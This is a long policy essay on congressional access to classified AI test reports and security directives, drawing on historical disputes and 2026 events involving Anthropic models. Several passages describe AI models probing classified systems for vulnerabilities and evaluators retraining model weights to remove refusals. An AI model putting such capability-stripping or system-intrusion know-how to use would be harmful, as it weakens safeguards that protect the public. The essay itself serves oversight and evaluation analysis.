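The representative has taken the House oath and can read the report in a secure room. She would most like to bring the aide who handles AI in her office. He has a degree in computer science and a Top Secret clearance, but he cannot read the report because the House bars personal aides from sensitive compartmented information. Sharing him with the committee would not help, since the House treats shared aides as personal staff. The committee could hire him outright, and its chair could then request the approval, but the request would take time and he would no longer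 work for the representative.

She can turn to Science Committee aides who already have SCI access, if there are any. A committee that mostly dealt with a civilian standards institute may have had little reason to request that access for many people. The intelligence committee's aides may have read the same report, but she would need that committee's agreement to discuss it with them.

The senator has more options. He can have three cleared personal aides because he sits on Armed Services, one of the committees whose members get an extra place. The guide lists no ban on SCI for these aides, though each would still need SCI approval and a need to know. A fellow on loan from an executive agency could also help, and might know more about network attacks than his own aides. But a fellow from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, may be reluctant to criticise the employer he will return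 to.

Aides to the Senate Armed Services Committee are likely to know the National Security Agency, since the committee oversees the Defense Department, which includes the agency. Some of the senator's colleagues may have already seen the report, because the resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee gives a seat to one member of each party from Armed Services.

Both legislators may read the same pages. The senator could discuss them with several people who understand them, but the representative might have nobody, even though her committee questioned the White House science director in July.

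### What it costs to read alone

Senator Jay Rockefeller became the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003. On 17 July, officials told him that President Bush had authorised the NSA to eavesdrop on the international communications of US residents without court orders. His staff said this was his first briefing on the programme, UPI (2005) reported.

Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. He wrote the letter by hand because he could not tell even a typist about the programme, according to the Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*. He said the activities raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" (quoted in Media Matters, 2006). Because he could not consult staff or his own lawyer, he felt unable to evaluate or endorse the programme. He released his copy in December 2005, when Bush was publicly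 defending the wiretaps.

According to The Washington Times (2005), Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, said that senators had significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness" was not one of them. Cheney later suggested that Rockefeller had written the letter to protect himself. He said everybody in the briefings had "signed up" to the programme and nobody had objected, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*.

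Roberts had a point, because the committee's senior Democrat could have done more than write a letter, such as pressing for the committee's lawyer to attend a second briefing. But Cheney's reply shows the danger of briefing legislators without their advisers. A senator who cannot tell whether a programme is lawful or how it works has little basis for objecting at the briefing, and officials can later treat his silence as consent.

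An AI test requires at least as much technical judgement. On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Banking Committee hearing that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An anonymous official quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) said the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

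An expert aide with the test report could have told Warner whether the test involved only finding a vulnerability or also exploiting it. Without the report, it is hard to know whether Rudd overstated the result, Warner misunderstood it or the official played it down.

### The June 2025 limits

The executive branch can also cut off Congress's access to classified material without changing these rules. After American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in an early assessment that the attack had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes obliterated their targets. Axios' *Democrats rage as Trump limits classified intel sharing with Congress* reports that officials shared the assessment with Congress late on a Monday, and that CNN and *The New York Times* had published details by Tuesday afternoon.

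That Wednesday, the White House said it would share less intelligence with Congress. It planned to post fewer documents on CAPNET, the network that carries classified material to Congress, NBC News reported in *White House to limit intelligence sharing with Congress*. House Republican leaders considered their own restrictions, including reserving the most sensitive material for key committee chairs and the Gang of Eight. Speaker Mike Johnson did not rule out ending classified briefings for the whole House, according to Grayer (2025), *House GOP leadership discussing new ways to limit classified information*. A Republican outside the intelligence committee told Grayer they would "resist loudly" if leaders limited access.

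Ordinary members were the most vulnerable to losing access, because the duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" covers only the intelligence committees. But even a statutory duty may not prevent short interruptions. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a republished Reuters story from November 2026, reports that legislators and aides briefly stopped receiving reports from the director of national intelligence after the Iran strikes. It happened again in January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president. The director's office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025, and resumed only after Jay Clayton took over the following August.

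A committee that loses access for even a few weeks could miss most of a 30-day review of an AI model and see the results only after the developer has released it.

### Would more cleared aides mean more leaks?

One argument for limiting access is the number of people who could gain it. The House's 435 voting members can have up to 870 cleared personal aides between them. Letting one aide in each office read SCI would add as many as 435 readers of some of the government's most sensitive material. Any of them might leak it or attract a foreign spy, and investigators would have more suspects after a leak. AI companies might also become less willing to join a voluntary review if they expected hundreds of congressional aides to read about their models' weaknesses.

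The Iran leak is weak evidence that Congress is the problem. An administration source said the assessment leaked almost as soon as officials posted it for Congress. The timing is suspicious, but people in the executive branch had access too. When NBC News asked Johnson whether the leak came from Congress, he said, "That's my suspicion." Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, called the leak unacceptable and wanted a full investigation, but he objected to cutting off Congress because of "unsubstantiated speculation". The White House said the FBI was investigating, according to The Daily Beast's *Dems Rage Against Trump’s Block on Intel After Massive Iran Leak*.

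It is also odd to admit members while excluding their aides. An aide has to obtain a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and attend annual security briefings, and can lose both the clearance and the job for a violation. A representative only has to take an oath, and a senator does not have to do even that. The House ban on SCI for personal aides limits the number of readers without selecting the most trustworthy ones.

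The risk of leaks is a good reason not to give every House office SCI access, but a much weaker reason to leave the Science Committee without experts. Five more aides with SCI access would be few compared with the 435 House offices, and they could help every member of the committee. The chair could request their clearances without changing House rules, though the NSA would still have to accept that a science committee's staff had a need to know.

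## Access tiers: from an oral briefing to the full document

An agency that agrees to share an AI test report with a legislator still has to decide how. An official could describe the results in a half-hour meeting, or hand over the whole report and the logs it is based on. A legislator with every necessary approval may still learn very little if the agency offers only the meeting.

The table lists seven access tiers, from least to most revealing. An "unwilling holder" is an agency or company that has to provide some access but doesn't want the reader to notice the worst parts. The leak-risk entries are rough judgements because the risk depends heavily on how many people read the material.

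| Tier | What the reader can verify | What an unwilling holder can still hide | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral briefing | Little beyond whether the official's answers are consistent | Anything nobody asks about, and later what the official actually said | Lowest: few listeners and no paper |
| Written summary | Whether the account fits later statements and other holders' accounts | Failed tests, caveats and anything else the author leaves out | Low, if it omits technical detail |
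| Redacted text | The remaining wording, and roughly how much is missing | Embarrassing passages deleted as "sensitive" | Low to moderate: an expert may be able to fill gaps |
| Supervised reading without copies | The exact wording, as far as the reader can follow and remember it | Problems that only slow comparison or expert help would reveal | Moderate: readers remember the main findings but few details |
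| Sample of originals checked against summaries | Whether the sampled summaries are accurate, and so how far to trust the rest | A rare misleading summary, or a document missing from the list | Moderate: readers see full details of only a few documents |
| Full text with notes | Figures and reasoning, checked against other evidence over weeks | Errors in the data behind the text | High: notes can reach people who never saw the original |
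| Full text with underlying data | Whether the data support the conclusions | Tests nobody ran and records nobody kept | Highest: raw logs may contain working attacks |

In the invented NSA report from earlier, a model broke into a simulated power company's network in nine of twenty attempts. An official giving an oral briefing might mention only that the model had crossed the threshold. A written summary might add the score. A redacted copy could show the number of attempts but hide how many succeeded. A legislator who read the full text under supervision would see both numbers, but might have forgotten the caveats a week later. If she were allowed to take notes, she could compare the score with the developer's own figures. She would need the logs to learn whether the testers had given the model hints in some of the nine successful attempts.

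The order of the tiers is not strict. Checking a sample suits a large file of similar documents, such as incident reports, but a legislator would usually learn more about a single long report through supervised reading. At every tier, the holder can fail to mention that another document exists, so it helps to ask for a list of documents before bargaining over any of them.

### United States v. AT&T

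In 1976 a House subcommittee chaired by John Moss was investigating warrantless wiretaps that the government had placed on national security grounds. The FBI ran the taps over lines it leased from AT&T. For each tap, it sent AT&T a letter identifying the target line by telephone number, address or some other number. The subcommittee subpoenaed the letters, and AT&T was ready to hand them over.

The White House offered different documents instead. The Attorney General had authorised each tap on the basis of a memorandum about its purpose, and the Justice Department was tentatively willing to show the subcommittee's staff edited copies of the memoranda on foreign intelligence taps. A generic description such as "Middle Eastern diplomat" would replace anything that identified the target. The appeals court pointed out in its first opinion, *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph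 Company et al* (Leventhal, 1976), that these memoranda were likely to be more useful to Congress than the letters and less dangerous if they leaked.

The two sides nearly reached a deal. AT&T would give the subcommittee a list of the dates of the letters, and the FBI would sort the taps into domestic and foreign ones. The subcommittee would start with 1972 and 1975. It would get almost complete memoranda on the domestic taps, and its staff would read a sample of the edited memoranda on the foreign ones at the FBI. AT&T's list would have kept the FBI from quietly leaving out a tap that appeared in the company's records. A committee could use an AI developer's record of government test sessions in the same way, to check that an agency had listed all its tests.

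The deal collapsed over who would check that the memoranda had been edited honestly. The subcommittee wanted three aides with security clearances, two of whom had worked for the FBI or CIA, to compare some of them with the originals and bring back notes. The White House refused, because House rules let any member see a committee's records, and offered to let Moss inspect the originals himself. The subcommittee turned that down. President Ford then proposed that the Attorney General certify the descriptions, with appeals going to the president. Under that plan, the executive branch would have vouched for its own candour in an investigation of whether it had abused its powers. Moss rejected the offer the same day.

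Ford wrote to the full committee's chairman, in a letter now in the Ford Library, that obeying the subpoena would involve "unacceptable risks of disclosure". He told AT&T not to comply, and when the company seemed likely to comply anyway, the Justice Department sued to stop it.

The government had serious reasons to fear a leak, which could have embarrassed countries whose diplomats the United States was bugging and exposed the agents who had helped to identify foreign spies. A complete set of letters would also have shown hostile intelligence services which of their agents the FBI had not found. Before the subpoena, the letters had been scattered among AT&T's local companies, and gathering them in one place created a target for theft. (A committee that collected every test report on every frontier model would create a similar target.) Moss replied that few members used their right to see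 such papers, that members could not make copies, and that the subcommittee logged each visit.

The trial judge sided with the president, but in 1976 the appeals court declined to rule for either side. It kept most of the ban on AT&T in place and sent the parties back to negotiate. It suggested a compromise in which a few aides with clearances acceptable to the executive would compare some edited memoranda with the originals. Their notes would stay sealed unless Congress claimed that a description was inaccurate, in which case a judge would read the papers in private and decide.

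The new Carter administration eventually offered to show the subcommittee 10 of the 217 original memoranda on foreign taps, but reserved the right to replace any that were extraordinarily sensitive. The subcommittee demanded 25 per cent, or about 54. It also objected to relying on a judge, who would not know which details mattered to the investigation.

In October 1977 the court largely adopted the administration's number. According to Leventhal (1977), the subcommittee's staff would choose 10 originals at random and compare them with the edited versions. The executive could replace one only by persuading a judge, in private, that the edited version was fair and accurate, and by meeting a "very heavy burden" to show that the replacement was necessary. If replacements became frequent, the sample might have to grow. If the check uncovered cheating, the court would reconsider how much Congress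 needed to see.

The court also addressed the risk that the Justice Department would withhold information by reclassifying it. During the negotiations the department had widened its definition of "foreign" surveillance to include some people whom foreign powers were trying to recruit but who were not knowingly working for them. The subcommittee could then have read the records of those taps only in edited form, rather than almost in full. The court told the department to flag every disputed case in the two sample years. An agency could similarly hide a failed AI evaluation by, for example, relabelling it a "pilot", and a sample of the remaining evaluations would not reveal it.

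The ruling rejected both sides' claims to absolute authority, so it is a good precedent for a committee facing an agency that refuses any independent check. But the court decided only what this subcommittee needed at the time, and did not give committees a general right to originals. The litigation was also slow, with sixteen months between the subpoena and the second ruling, compared with the 30-day review window for a new AI model.

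### How much a sample can catch

Suppose that 5 per cent of an agency's summaries are misleading and that a reader would recognise a misleading one on seeing the original. If the reader checks *n* summaries drawn at random from a very large file, the chance of finding at least one misleading summary is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, because each has a 95 per cent chance of not being misleading.

For a small file, the exact figures differ slightly because a reader cannot draw the same document twice. The table compares a very large file with one the size of AT&T's, where 5 per cent is about 11 memoranda. The last column assumes that the agency lied about only one document.

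| Sample size | 5% misleading, very large file | 11 misleading out of 217 | 1 misleading out of 217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 81% | 14% |
| 60 | 95% | 97% | 28% |

With the court's sample of 10, the subcommittee would more likely than not have missed the problem. The roughly 54 documents it demanded would have given it a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one example of it. A clean sample of 10 is also weak reassurance, because even if a quarter of the summaries were misleading, 10 random checks would find nothing wrong about one time in twenty.

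The subcommittee was right that 10 was too few to establish that the summaries were reliable, but it was wrong to base its case for more on a fixed percentage. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide for the auditors who work for Congress, rejects the rule that a sample must always be a certain percentage of the whole. As the table shows, a sample of 60 documents is about as informative for an enormous file as for one of 217, so a committee checking 12,000 AI incident reports would not need to read 3,000 of them.

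Leventhal acknowledged the objection but replied that a sample can serve to deter as well as to support statistical extrapolation. An official who has misdescribed 11 memoranda faces a 41 per cent chance of exposure with a sample of 10, which should worry anyone who values his career. However, if he hides only the most damaging document, which he has most reason to hide, the risk falls to 5 per cent.

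A committee should therefore not rely on random sampling alone. It could also choose some documents deliberately, such as those about the most capable models or those with the longest deletions. The agency should not learn which documents will be checked until it has finished the summaries, and it should not be able to swap them freely. If it could replace any document it disliked, the committee might find nothing even in a sample of 60.

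### The Senate's study of CIA detention

Even the full document may not be enough if its holder controls the room where people read it. The Senate intelligence committee's study of how the CIA detained and interrogated terrorism suspects began with an argument over whether documents could replace videotapes of interrogations. *The New York Times* revealed in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed the tapes. The agency's director told the committee that its operational cables (written messages from the field) were "a more than adequate representation" of the tapes, and offered to let the committee read them.

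Two Senate Intelligence Committee aides spent many months of nights and weekends at the CIA reading cables about its interrogations. *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (Feinstein, 2014), a Senate speech by Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee from 2009, recounts that the cables showed the interrogations were far harsher than the agency had described in its briefings. Nobody could check the cables against the tapes of the interrogations, because the tapes had been destroyed.

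In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review. It wanted the documents delivered to its own offices, but Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, instead offered access to millions of pages at a secure site in Virginia. The committee accepted on the condition that the CIA provide a stand-alone computer system with a drive separated from CIA networks. The only CIA employees allowed into the system would be technical staff, who could not share what they found there with colleagues unless the committee allowed it.

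The CIA gave the committee more than 6.2 million pages, and staff could print or copy important ones for their own use inside the building. But the pages came without an index, and staff had to ask for a search tool. The CIA also hired outside contractors to read every page several times before release, to check for irrelevant material and material over which the president might claim privilege. This review was meant to protect secrets, but it gave the documents to contractors who, as Feinstein complained, would not otherwise have had access to them.

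CIA personnel also removed documents that the agency had already supplied, taking about 870 documents or pages off the committee's system in February 2010 and about 50 more in May. When staff noticed, the CIA first denied it, then blamed technical contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised, and both the agency and the White House promised that it would not happen again.

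Later that year, staff found drafts of an internal CIA analysis of the same documents, now known as the Panetta review. According to Feinstein, it acknowledged significant wrongdoing, including some of the facts the CIA later disputed in its official 2013 response to the committee's study. Most of the review then disappeared from the committee's system too. Sometime after the official response, staff took a printed part of the review to a safe in the Senate.

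The move is the weakest point in the committee's case because it bypassed a safeguard the committee had accepted. The 2009 agreement called for CIA reviewers to check documents before they left the building, mainly to remove the names of junior personnel and of countries that had hosted detention sites. Feinstein said that her staff had made those deletions themselves and that no law prevented the move. She also had good reason to fear that the document would disappear again.

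In January 2014 the CIA searched the committee's side of the system before Director John Brennan met with Feinstein that month. The CIA's letter to Feinstein (2014) gives Brennan's account of the meeting. He wrote that he had paused the inquiry to tell the committee's leaders before ordering a full security review, and that the reviewers would have no contact with the CIA personnel who had been dealing with the study.

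The CIA Office of Inspector General concluded in July 2014 that five employees (two lawyers and three technical staff) were responsible for improper access to the committee's files. Security officers had also searched all the Senate investigators' emails on the network by keyword and read some of them, according to Reuters' *concedes it spied on U.S. Senate investigators, apologizes*. Brennan apologised. The inspector general had told the Justice Department about possible breaches of computer fraud and wiretapping laws, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014). PBS's *CIA director apologizes Senate computer searches* reported that the department had declined to prosecute as of that summer. The CIA had also asked the department to investigate the committee's staff.

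The committee finished a 6,300-page study despite all this, so the arrangement was not a failure. But it took more than three and a half years, and the agency under investigation could see what the investigators had found interesting. A committee negotiating to read AI test records on an agency's or company's premises could ask for a dated inventory of everything supplied and keep it in the committee's own safe, so that it would notice if anything disappeared. It could also ask to use its own computers for notes and drafts, so that the holder would control only the original records.

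### Access for outside evaluators of AI models

Outside evaluators bargain with AI developers over access in much the same way. Some can only send a model questions and read its answers. Others can examine or modify the model itself, and some can also interview the developer's staff and read its internal documents.

In its covert chatbot tests, GAO could only send questions, as any customer might, but that was enough to show that the products' safeguards could fail. Showing that safeguards will hold is much harder. If a chatbot refuses to help, the evaluator may not know whether it could have answered, and a more persistent questioner might get an answer later.

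An evaluator with access to a model's internals can learn more about it. The most important internals are the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. An evaluator who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and see what it could do for someone who stole it. Anyone can do this with openly released models such as DeepSeek's.

An American company that keeps its weights secret would be handing over one of its most valuable trade secrets if it gave them to an evaluator. It could instead let the evaluator work on the company's computers, but the evaluator would then face the same problem as the Senate staff, because the company could see which weaknesses the evaluator was looking for and might correct only those. The company could also offer a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, which would let the evaluator answer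 some of the same questions without access to the weights.

Evaluators can learn about the company from its staff and documents. They cannot find out by questioning a finished model whether the developer dropped a test after bad early results or whether a manager overruled a warning. An evaluator who has the weights but no documents may know a good deal about what the model can do and almost nothing about how carefully the company decided to release it.

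The table matches some safety questions to the least access needed to answer them well. A legislator often needs less access than the evaluator, provided the evaluator is independent of the developer and can report freely.

| Safety question | What the evaluator needs | What the legislator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a customer get dangerous help from the product? | Queries to the version on sale | A written summary that gives the number of attempts |
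| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | A version without safeguards | A redacted report with the scores left in |
| What could someone who stole the model do with it? | Access to the weights, including permission to retrain the model | The full findings, under supervision |
| Did the developer run the tests it claims to have run? | Staff, internal documents and test logs | A sample of originals checked against summaries |
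| Did managers ignore a warning before release? | Staff and internal messages | The full text of the relevant messages, with notes |

The access in the first row is the cheapest. A committee that only wants to know whether a chatbot on sale will help plan an attack can have its auditors buy a subscription, without negotiating with the developer. The committee does need to know how many times the auditors tried, which was the weak point of GAO's tests.

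### Redacted and unredacted risk reports

In a risk report, a developer explains which dangers it tested for, what it found, and why it considers the model safe enough to release. Some deletions from the public version protect the safeguards, but a developer keen to release the model may also be tempted to delete evidence against releasing it.

Suppose a company publishes a report concluding that its new model gives "little" help to would-be hackers, but blacks out two paragraphs of results. The missing paragraphs might describe an attack that the safeguards blocked, in which case the public version is fair, or one that the safeguards failed to block in a third of the attempts. Someone who reads only the public version cannot tell which.

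The wiretap case suggests a remedy. An outside reviewer could read both versions and say publicly whether the deletions remove anything that would change a reasonable reader's view of the risk, without revealing the attack. The company could also replace each deletion with a generic description, as the Justice Department did with its wiretap targets. A legislator would learn far more from "a method of disabling the safety filter, which worked in one attempt out of fifty" (another invented example) than from a black bar, and the description would be of little use to an attacker.

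If the reviewer says the deletions are fair, a legislator can reasonably use the public version for most purposes. If the reviewer objects, or the company refuses to let anyone compare the versions, a committee has a stronger case for asking to read the deleted passages itself. For a decision about one model, such as whether the government was right to restrict it, the committee would probably need the full text whatever the reviewer says, because a single disputed finding could decide it.

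Even an unredacted report contains only what its authors chose to record, so it cannot show how a model would have done on a test they did not run. In the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, a committee would need the full text of the finding to learn what the bypass had allowed the model to do. To check Anthropic's claim that rival products could do the same things, an evaluator would then have to give those products the same tasks, which would require only ordinary customer accounts.

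## Security directives withheld from Congress

Since 1947, presidents have set much of U.S. national security policy through written instructions to their officials, and they have seldom told Congress when they issued one. A committee cannot bargain over access to a document it does not know exists. A legislator who reads the NSA's report on an AI model can learn how the model performed, but she also needs to read the instructions to tell whether officials then treated the model as directed.

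### How presidents make policy out of sight

Executive orders are the most familiar kind of presidential instruction. *Presidential Directives*, Relyea's overview for the Congressional Research Service, attributes this largely to their long use and their publication in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette.

Presidents usually do not publish their security directives. The National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, circulates them to the senior officials who have to act on them. George H. W. Bush called his "national security directives", and Trump calls his "national security presidential memorandums", or NSPMs. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* suggests that Congress consider what authority the president claims for a directive rather than what it is called. Congress can amend a statute he relies on, but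 if he relies on the Constitution, he can argue that Congress has no right to interfere.

GAO, Congress's auditor, twice tried to find out what was in the directives. *National Security* (1988) reports that presidents had issued 1,042 since 1961, of which only 247 were unclassified. Of those 247, 116 set policy, ordered officials to carry it out or committed government resources. Twenty-six of the 116 dealt with domestic matters, and 22 committed resources, although Congress is supposed to control spending. The unclassified directives were not a safe guide to the other 795, since officials had presumably released the least sensitive ones first. *The Use of Presidential Directives to Make and Implement U.S. Policy* (1988), GAO's testimony that August, notes that the National Security Council did not routinely ask for Congress's views before issuing a directive or notify Congress afterwards.

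The second attempt went worse. John Conyers, who chaired a House subcommittee on national security, asked GAO to examine the first President Bush's directives, which numbered at least 51 by autumn 1990. According to GAO's *National Security* (1992), the council did not let the auditors see any. It had already told Conyers that if he pressed for even the title, number and a summary of each directive, advisers would urge the president to invoke executive privilege, his claimed right to withhold information from Congress.

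GAO could review only unclassified summaries of five directives, obtained from other sources. Four of the five made policy, on subjects ranging from Soviet immigration to government computer security. GAO also asked staff of the House intelligence committee and of both chambers' appropriations, armed services and foreign affairs committees whether they regularly received directives, and none did. Three committees had learned of particular directives only when the executive branch released something that cited one by number.

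The auditors could not say when, if ever, a directive had the force of law. Many executive orders do, because they rest on powers that Congress has delegated, but the directives did not seem to rest on statutes. This may make little difference in practice, because an agency head is unlikely to ignore the president's written instructions.

The council had some reason to be guarded. It said the directives covered nuclear weapons and arms control negotiations, and a leaked negotiating position would greatly help the other side. That risk justifies showing a directive only to a few people in a secure room, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse a subcommittee chairman a list of titles, unless the titles themselves reveal sensitive information.

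In June 1991, Conyers introduced a bill to set up a routine process for overseeing security directives, with two other senior Democrats as co-sponsors (Conyers, 1991, *It Is Time to Establish Congressional Oversight*). An earlier bill, which GAO described in 1988, would have required presidents to register their directives and disclose them to Congress. But when Trump issued a new directive on hacking in 2018, the House committee that oversees the military still did not automatically get a copy.

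The public sees even less. The privacy group EPIC complains in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity* that presidents too often set cybersecurity policy in documents unavailable to the public. EPIC's more recent list of Trump's memorandums, in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*, describes most entries in a sentence or more, but the entry for NSPM-6 is only "Not public".

### Seventeen months to read NSPM-13

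Directive 20, a classified order, governed American cyber operations under President Obama. Former officials said it required several agencies to approve any significant operation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020) instead describes a requirement for presidential approval of operations outside American networks. In 2018 Trump replaced the order with NSPM-13, which gave the military more freedom. The Pentagon's general counsel later said that under NSPM-13 the defence secretary could receive clearly defined powers to carry out urgent operations, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*.

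In September 2018 John Bolton, the national security adviser, announced that the president had reversed Obama's restraints, and said it was important for America's adversaries to know this. But the White House would not show the text of the directive to the House Armed Services Committee.

On 28 February 2019 Adam Smith, the committee's Democratic chairman, and Mac Thornberry, its senior Republican, requested the directive in a letter also signed by Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, the Democrat and Republican who led the subcommittee on emerging threats. They argued that delay would limit their ability to make informed decisions about the annual defence bill. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the committee's spokeswoman later told *The Wall Street Journal* that the White House had ignored them.

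The four were asking to see the new policy, not trying to stop it. Langevin supported giving the military more freedom to hit back at Russia, China and others, but wanted to be sure it did not act "in a Wild West fashion", according to Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* (2019). Congressional aides wanted to check that the memorandum set out how agencies would consult one another before an attack. The concern was practical because a cyberattack can spread beyond its target. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli program built to cripple Iran's nuclear computers, also affected industrial systems around the world.

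A senior official replied through the press that the administration kept Congress "appropriately informed" through briefings and documents. This was partly true. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* already required the Pentagon to brief the defence committees on its cyber operations every quarter and to report sensitive ones within 48 hours. The committees could learn from this what the military had done, but they needed to see the rule itself to judge whether the right people had approved those operations.

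Some senators were content without the memorandum. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity, told Roll Call that he was "very comfortable with the briefings" and did not need the document. That position was reasonable if he trusted the briefers not to leave anything out. Joe Manchin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was asked twice whether he had requested or seen the memorandum, and answered both times that he had had some briefings.

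In the week of 8 July, the House voted to add Langevin's amendment to its version of the fiscal 2020 defence bill. The amendment would have required the White House to turn over every national security presidential memorandum on the Pentagon's cyber operations. Because senators were so unconcerned, it was unclear whether the requirement would survive in the final bill.

The White House made a concession within days. At a conference on 20 July, Thornberry said the Obama administration had shown the committee its rules, but the Trump administration had changed them and been reluctant to share the new ones. He said he and his colleagues had to go to the White House counsel, who eventually told them, "OK, we will follow that precedent". Fifth Domain's *Will Congress finally see withheld cyber documents* concluded from this that the administration had apparently agreed to share the documents.

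Five months later the committee still had not read the rules. By then an anonymous official was saying that the administration had made them available and "No one took us up on it", according to Input's *The White House is broadening the country’s use of cyber weaponry*. The official gave no details. Perhaps an offer got lost or came with unacceptable conditions. Members who had written a letter and passed an amendment to get the rules seem very unlikely to have knowingly turned them down.

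### What the Act required

Trump signed the defence bill on 20 December 2019. It gave him 30 days to let congressional committees read copies of the documents on the Pentagon's cyberspace operations, Input reported. If the House amendment meant that committees would keep copies, this was less than the House had asked for. A House Democratic aide quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs bill easing congressional oversight of cyber policy* was satisfied that the administration could no longer claim that no law required it to share the memorandum.

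The Act also created two reporting duties that outlasted the dispute. Under section 1642, whenever the president delegates certain authorities for military cyber operations to the defence secretary, the secretary must notify both armed services committees in writing within 15 days and describe the authorities. Within 15 days of approving a plan for using them, he must also tell the committees the plan's objectives and the countries where the military may act. Section 1644 requires an annual report by 1 March on the previous year's named operations.

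In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020*, Trump (2019) listed dozens of provisions that might force him to disclose privileged information. He said he would treat them in line with his constitutional authority to control information whose disclosure could harm national security. The list includes section 1644 but not section 1642. Inside Cybersecurity's *Trump raises 'constitutional concerns' over requirement to report on military cyber operations* described this as an assertion of executive privilege to withhold the annual reports, but Trump only reserved the option to withhold information.

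The 30 days ran out on 19 January 2020, and members of the House committee first read NSPM-13 in early March. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee could also read it, so the House's efforts benefited senators who had not pressed for the text.

After reading the memorandum, Langevin said he was "now more confident that the necessary checks are in place", but "deeply disappointed" that getting access had taken more than 17 months. Sharing it earlier would have won over one of the administration's main critics sooner. Langevin still wanted better measures of success than a count of operations, and the memorandum could not provide them.

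Access to one directive can also become outdated quickly. In May 2022, after reports that President Biden was changing how the government approved cyber operations, Republican Representative Mike Gallagher urged him to leave NSPM-13 as it was, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022). Biden could replace the memorandum just as Trump had replaced Obama's. The duty in section 1642 is more durable because it applies to every new delegation, whatever the president calls the document. But it covers only military operations in cyberspace, so it would probably not apply to, for example, a secret presidential instruction about how the NSA should test AI models.

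### The order to Anthropic

Every copy of NSPM-13 was supposed to stay within the executive branch. But when the government sends a directive to a company, the company has a copy and may want to complain about it. Anthropic, for example, announced the order of 12 June 2026 on the day it arrived.

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Reuters saw a copy the following Monday and reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would therefore need a licence to export the models anywhere or transfer them to a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did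 not comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time.

A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 before its release on 9 June. If so, officials changed their minds within three days, and a legislator would ask what they had learned in between. Lutnick's stated fear about foreign spies does not explain the change, because those spies already existed on 9 June.

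The legal basis was also in doubt. Just Security's lawyers, who had not seen the text because it had yet to leak, thought the department was probably acting under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it "inform" a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreign national was far broader.

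The lawyers had the right statute, but Lutnick cited a different part of it, on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Other experts doubted that it applied, saying that export control regulations do not cover remote access. Customers generally use an AI model over the internet while the model stays on the company's computers. The opposing argument is that a foreign spy with access to a model can benefit from it wherever it runs. That may justify changing the regulations, but it does not show that the department already had the power.

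Legislators learned about the order mostly from Anthropic and the press. Duncan noted that Bloomberg had published the letter by 18 June. Senator Angus King, an independent, said on 16 June that he had not seen a full justification and was "a little skeptical" because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Mike Rounds, who still chaired the Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity, had been content with briefings on NSPM-13. He told reporters he had not yet been briefed on the reasoning for the order and would withhold judgement, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026).

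The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June gave him until 26 June to reply. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) lists their requests, including the department's technical evaluations, its legal authorities and its criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether other companies' models might face the same treatment.

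On 26 June the department allowed a defined set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. The first date matches the House deadline, but this is weak evidence that the House letter caused the change, because Anthropic's technical staff had been meeting officials almost every day and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting the company. Lifting the controls made the House letter less urgent but did not resolve the questions it raised.

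### The senators' letter

On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, sent nine questions to six senior officials. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). This format makes it harder for officials to withhold the whole answer on the grounds that part of it is classified.

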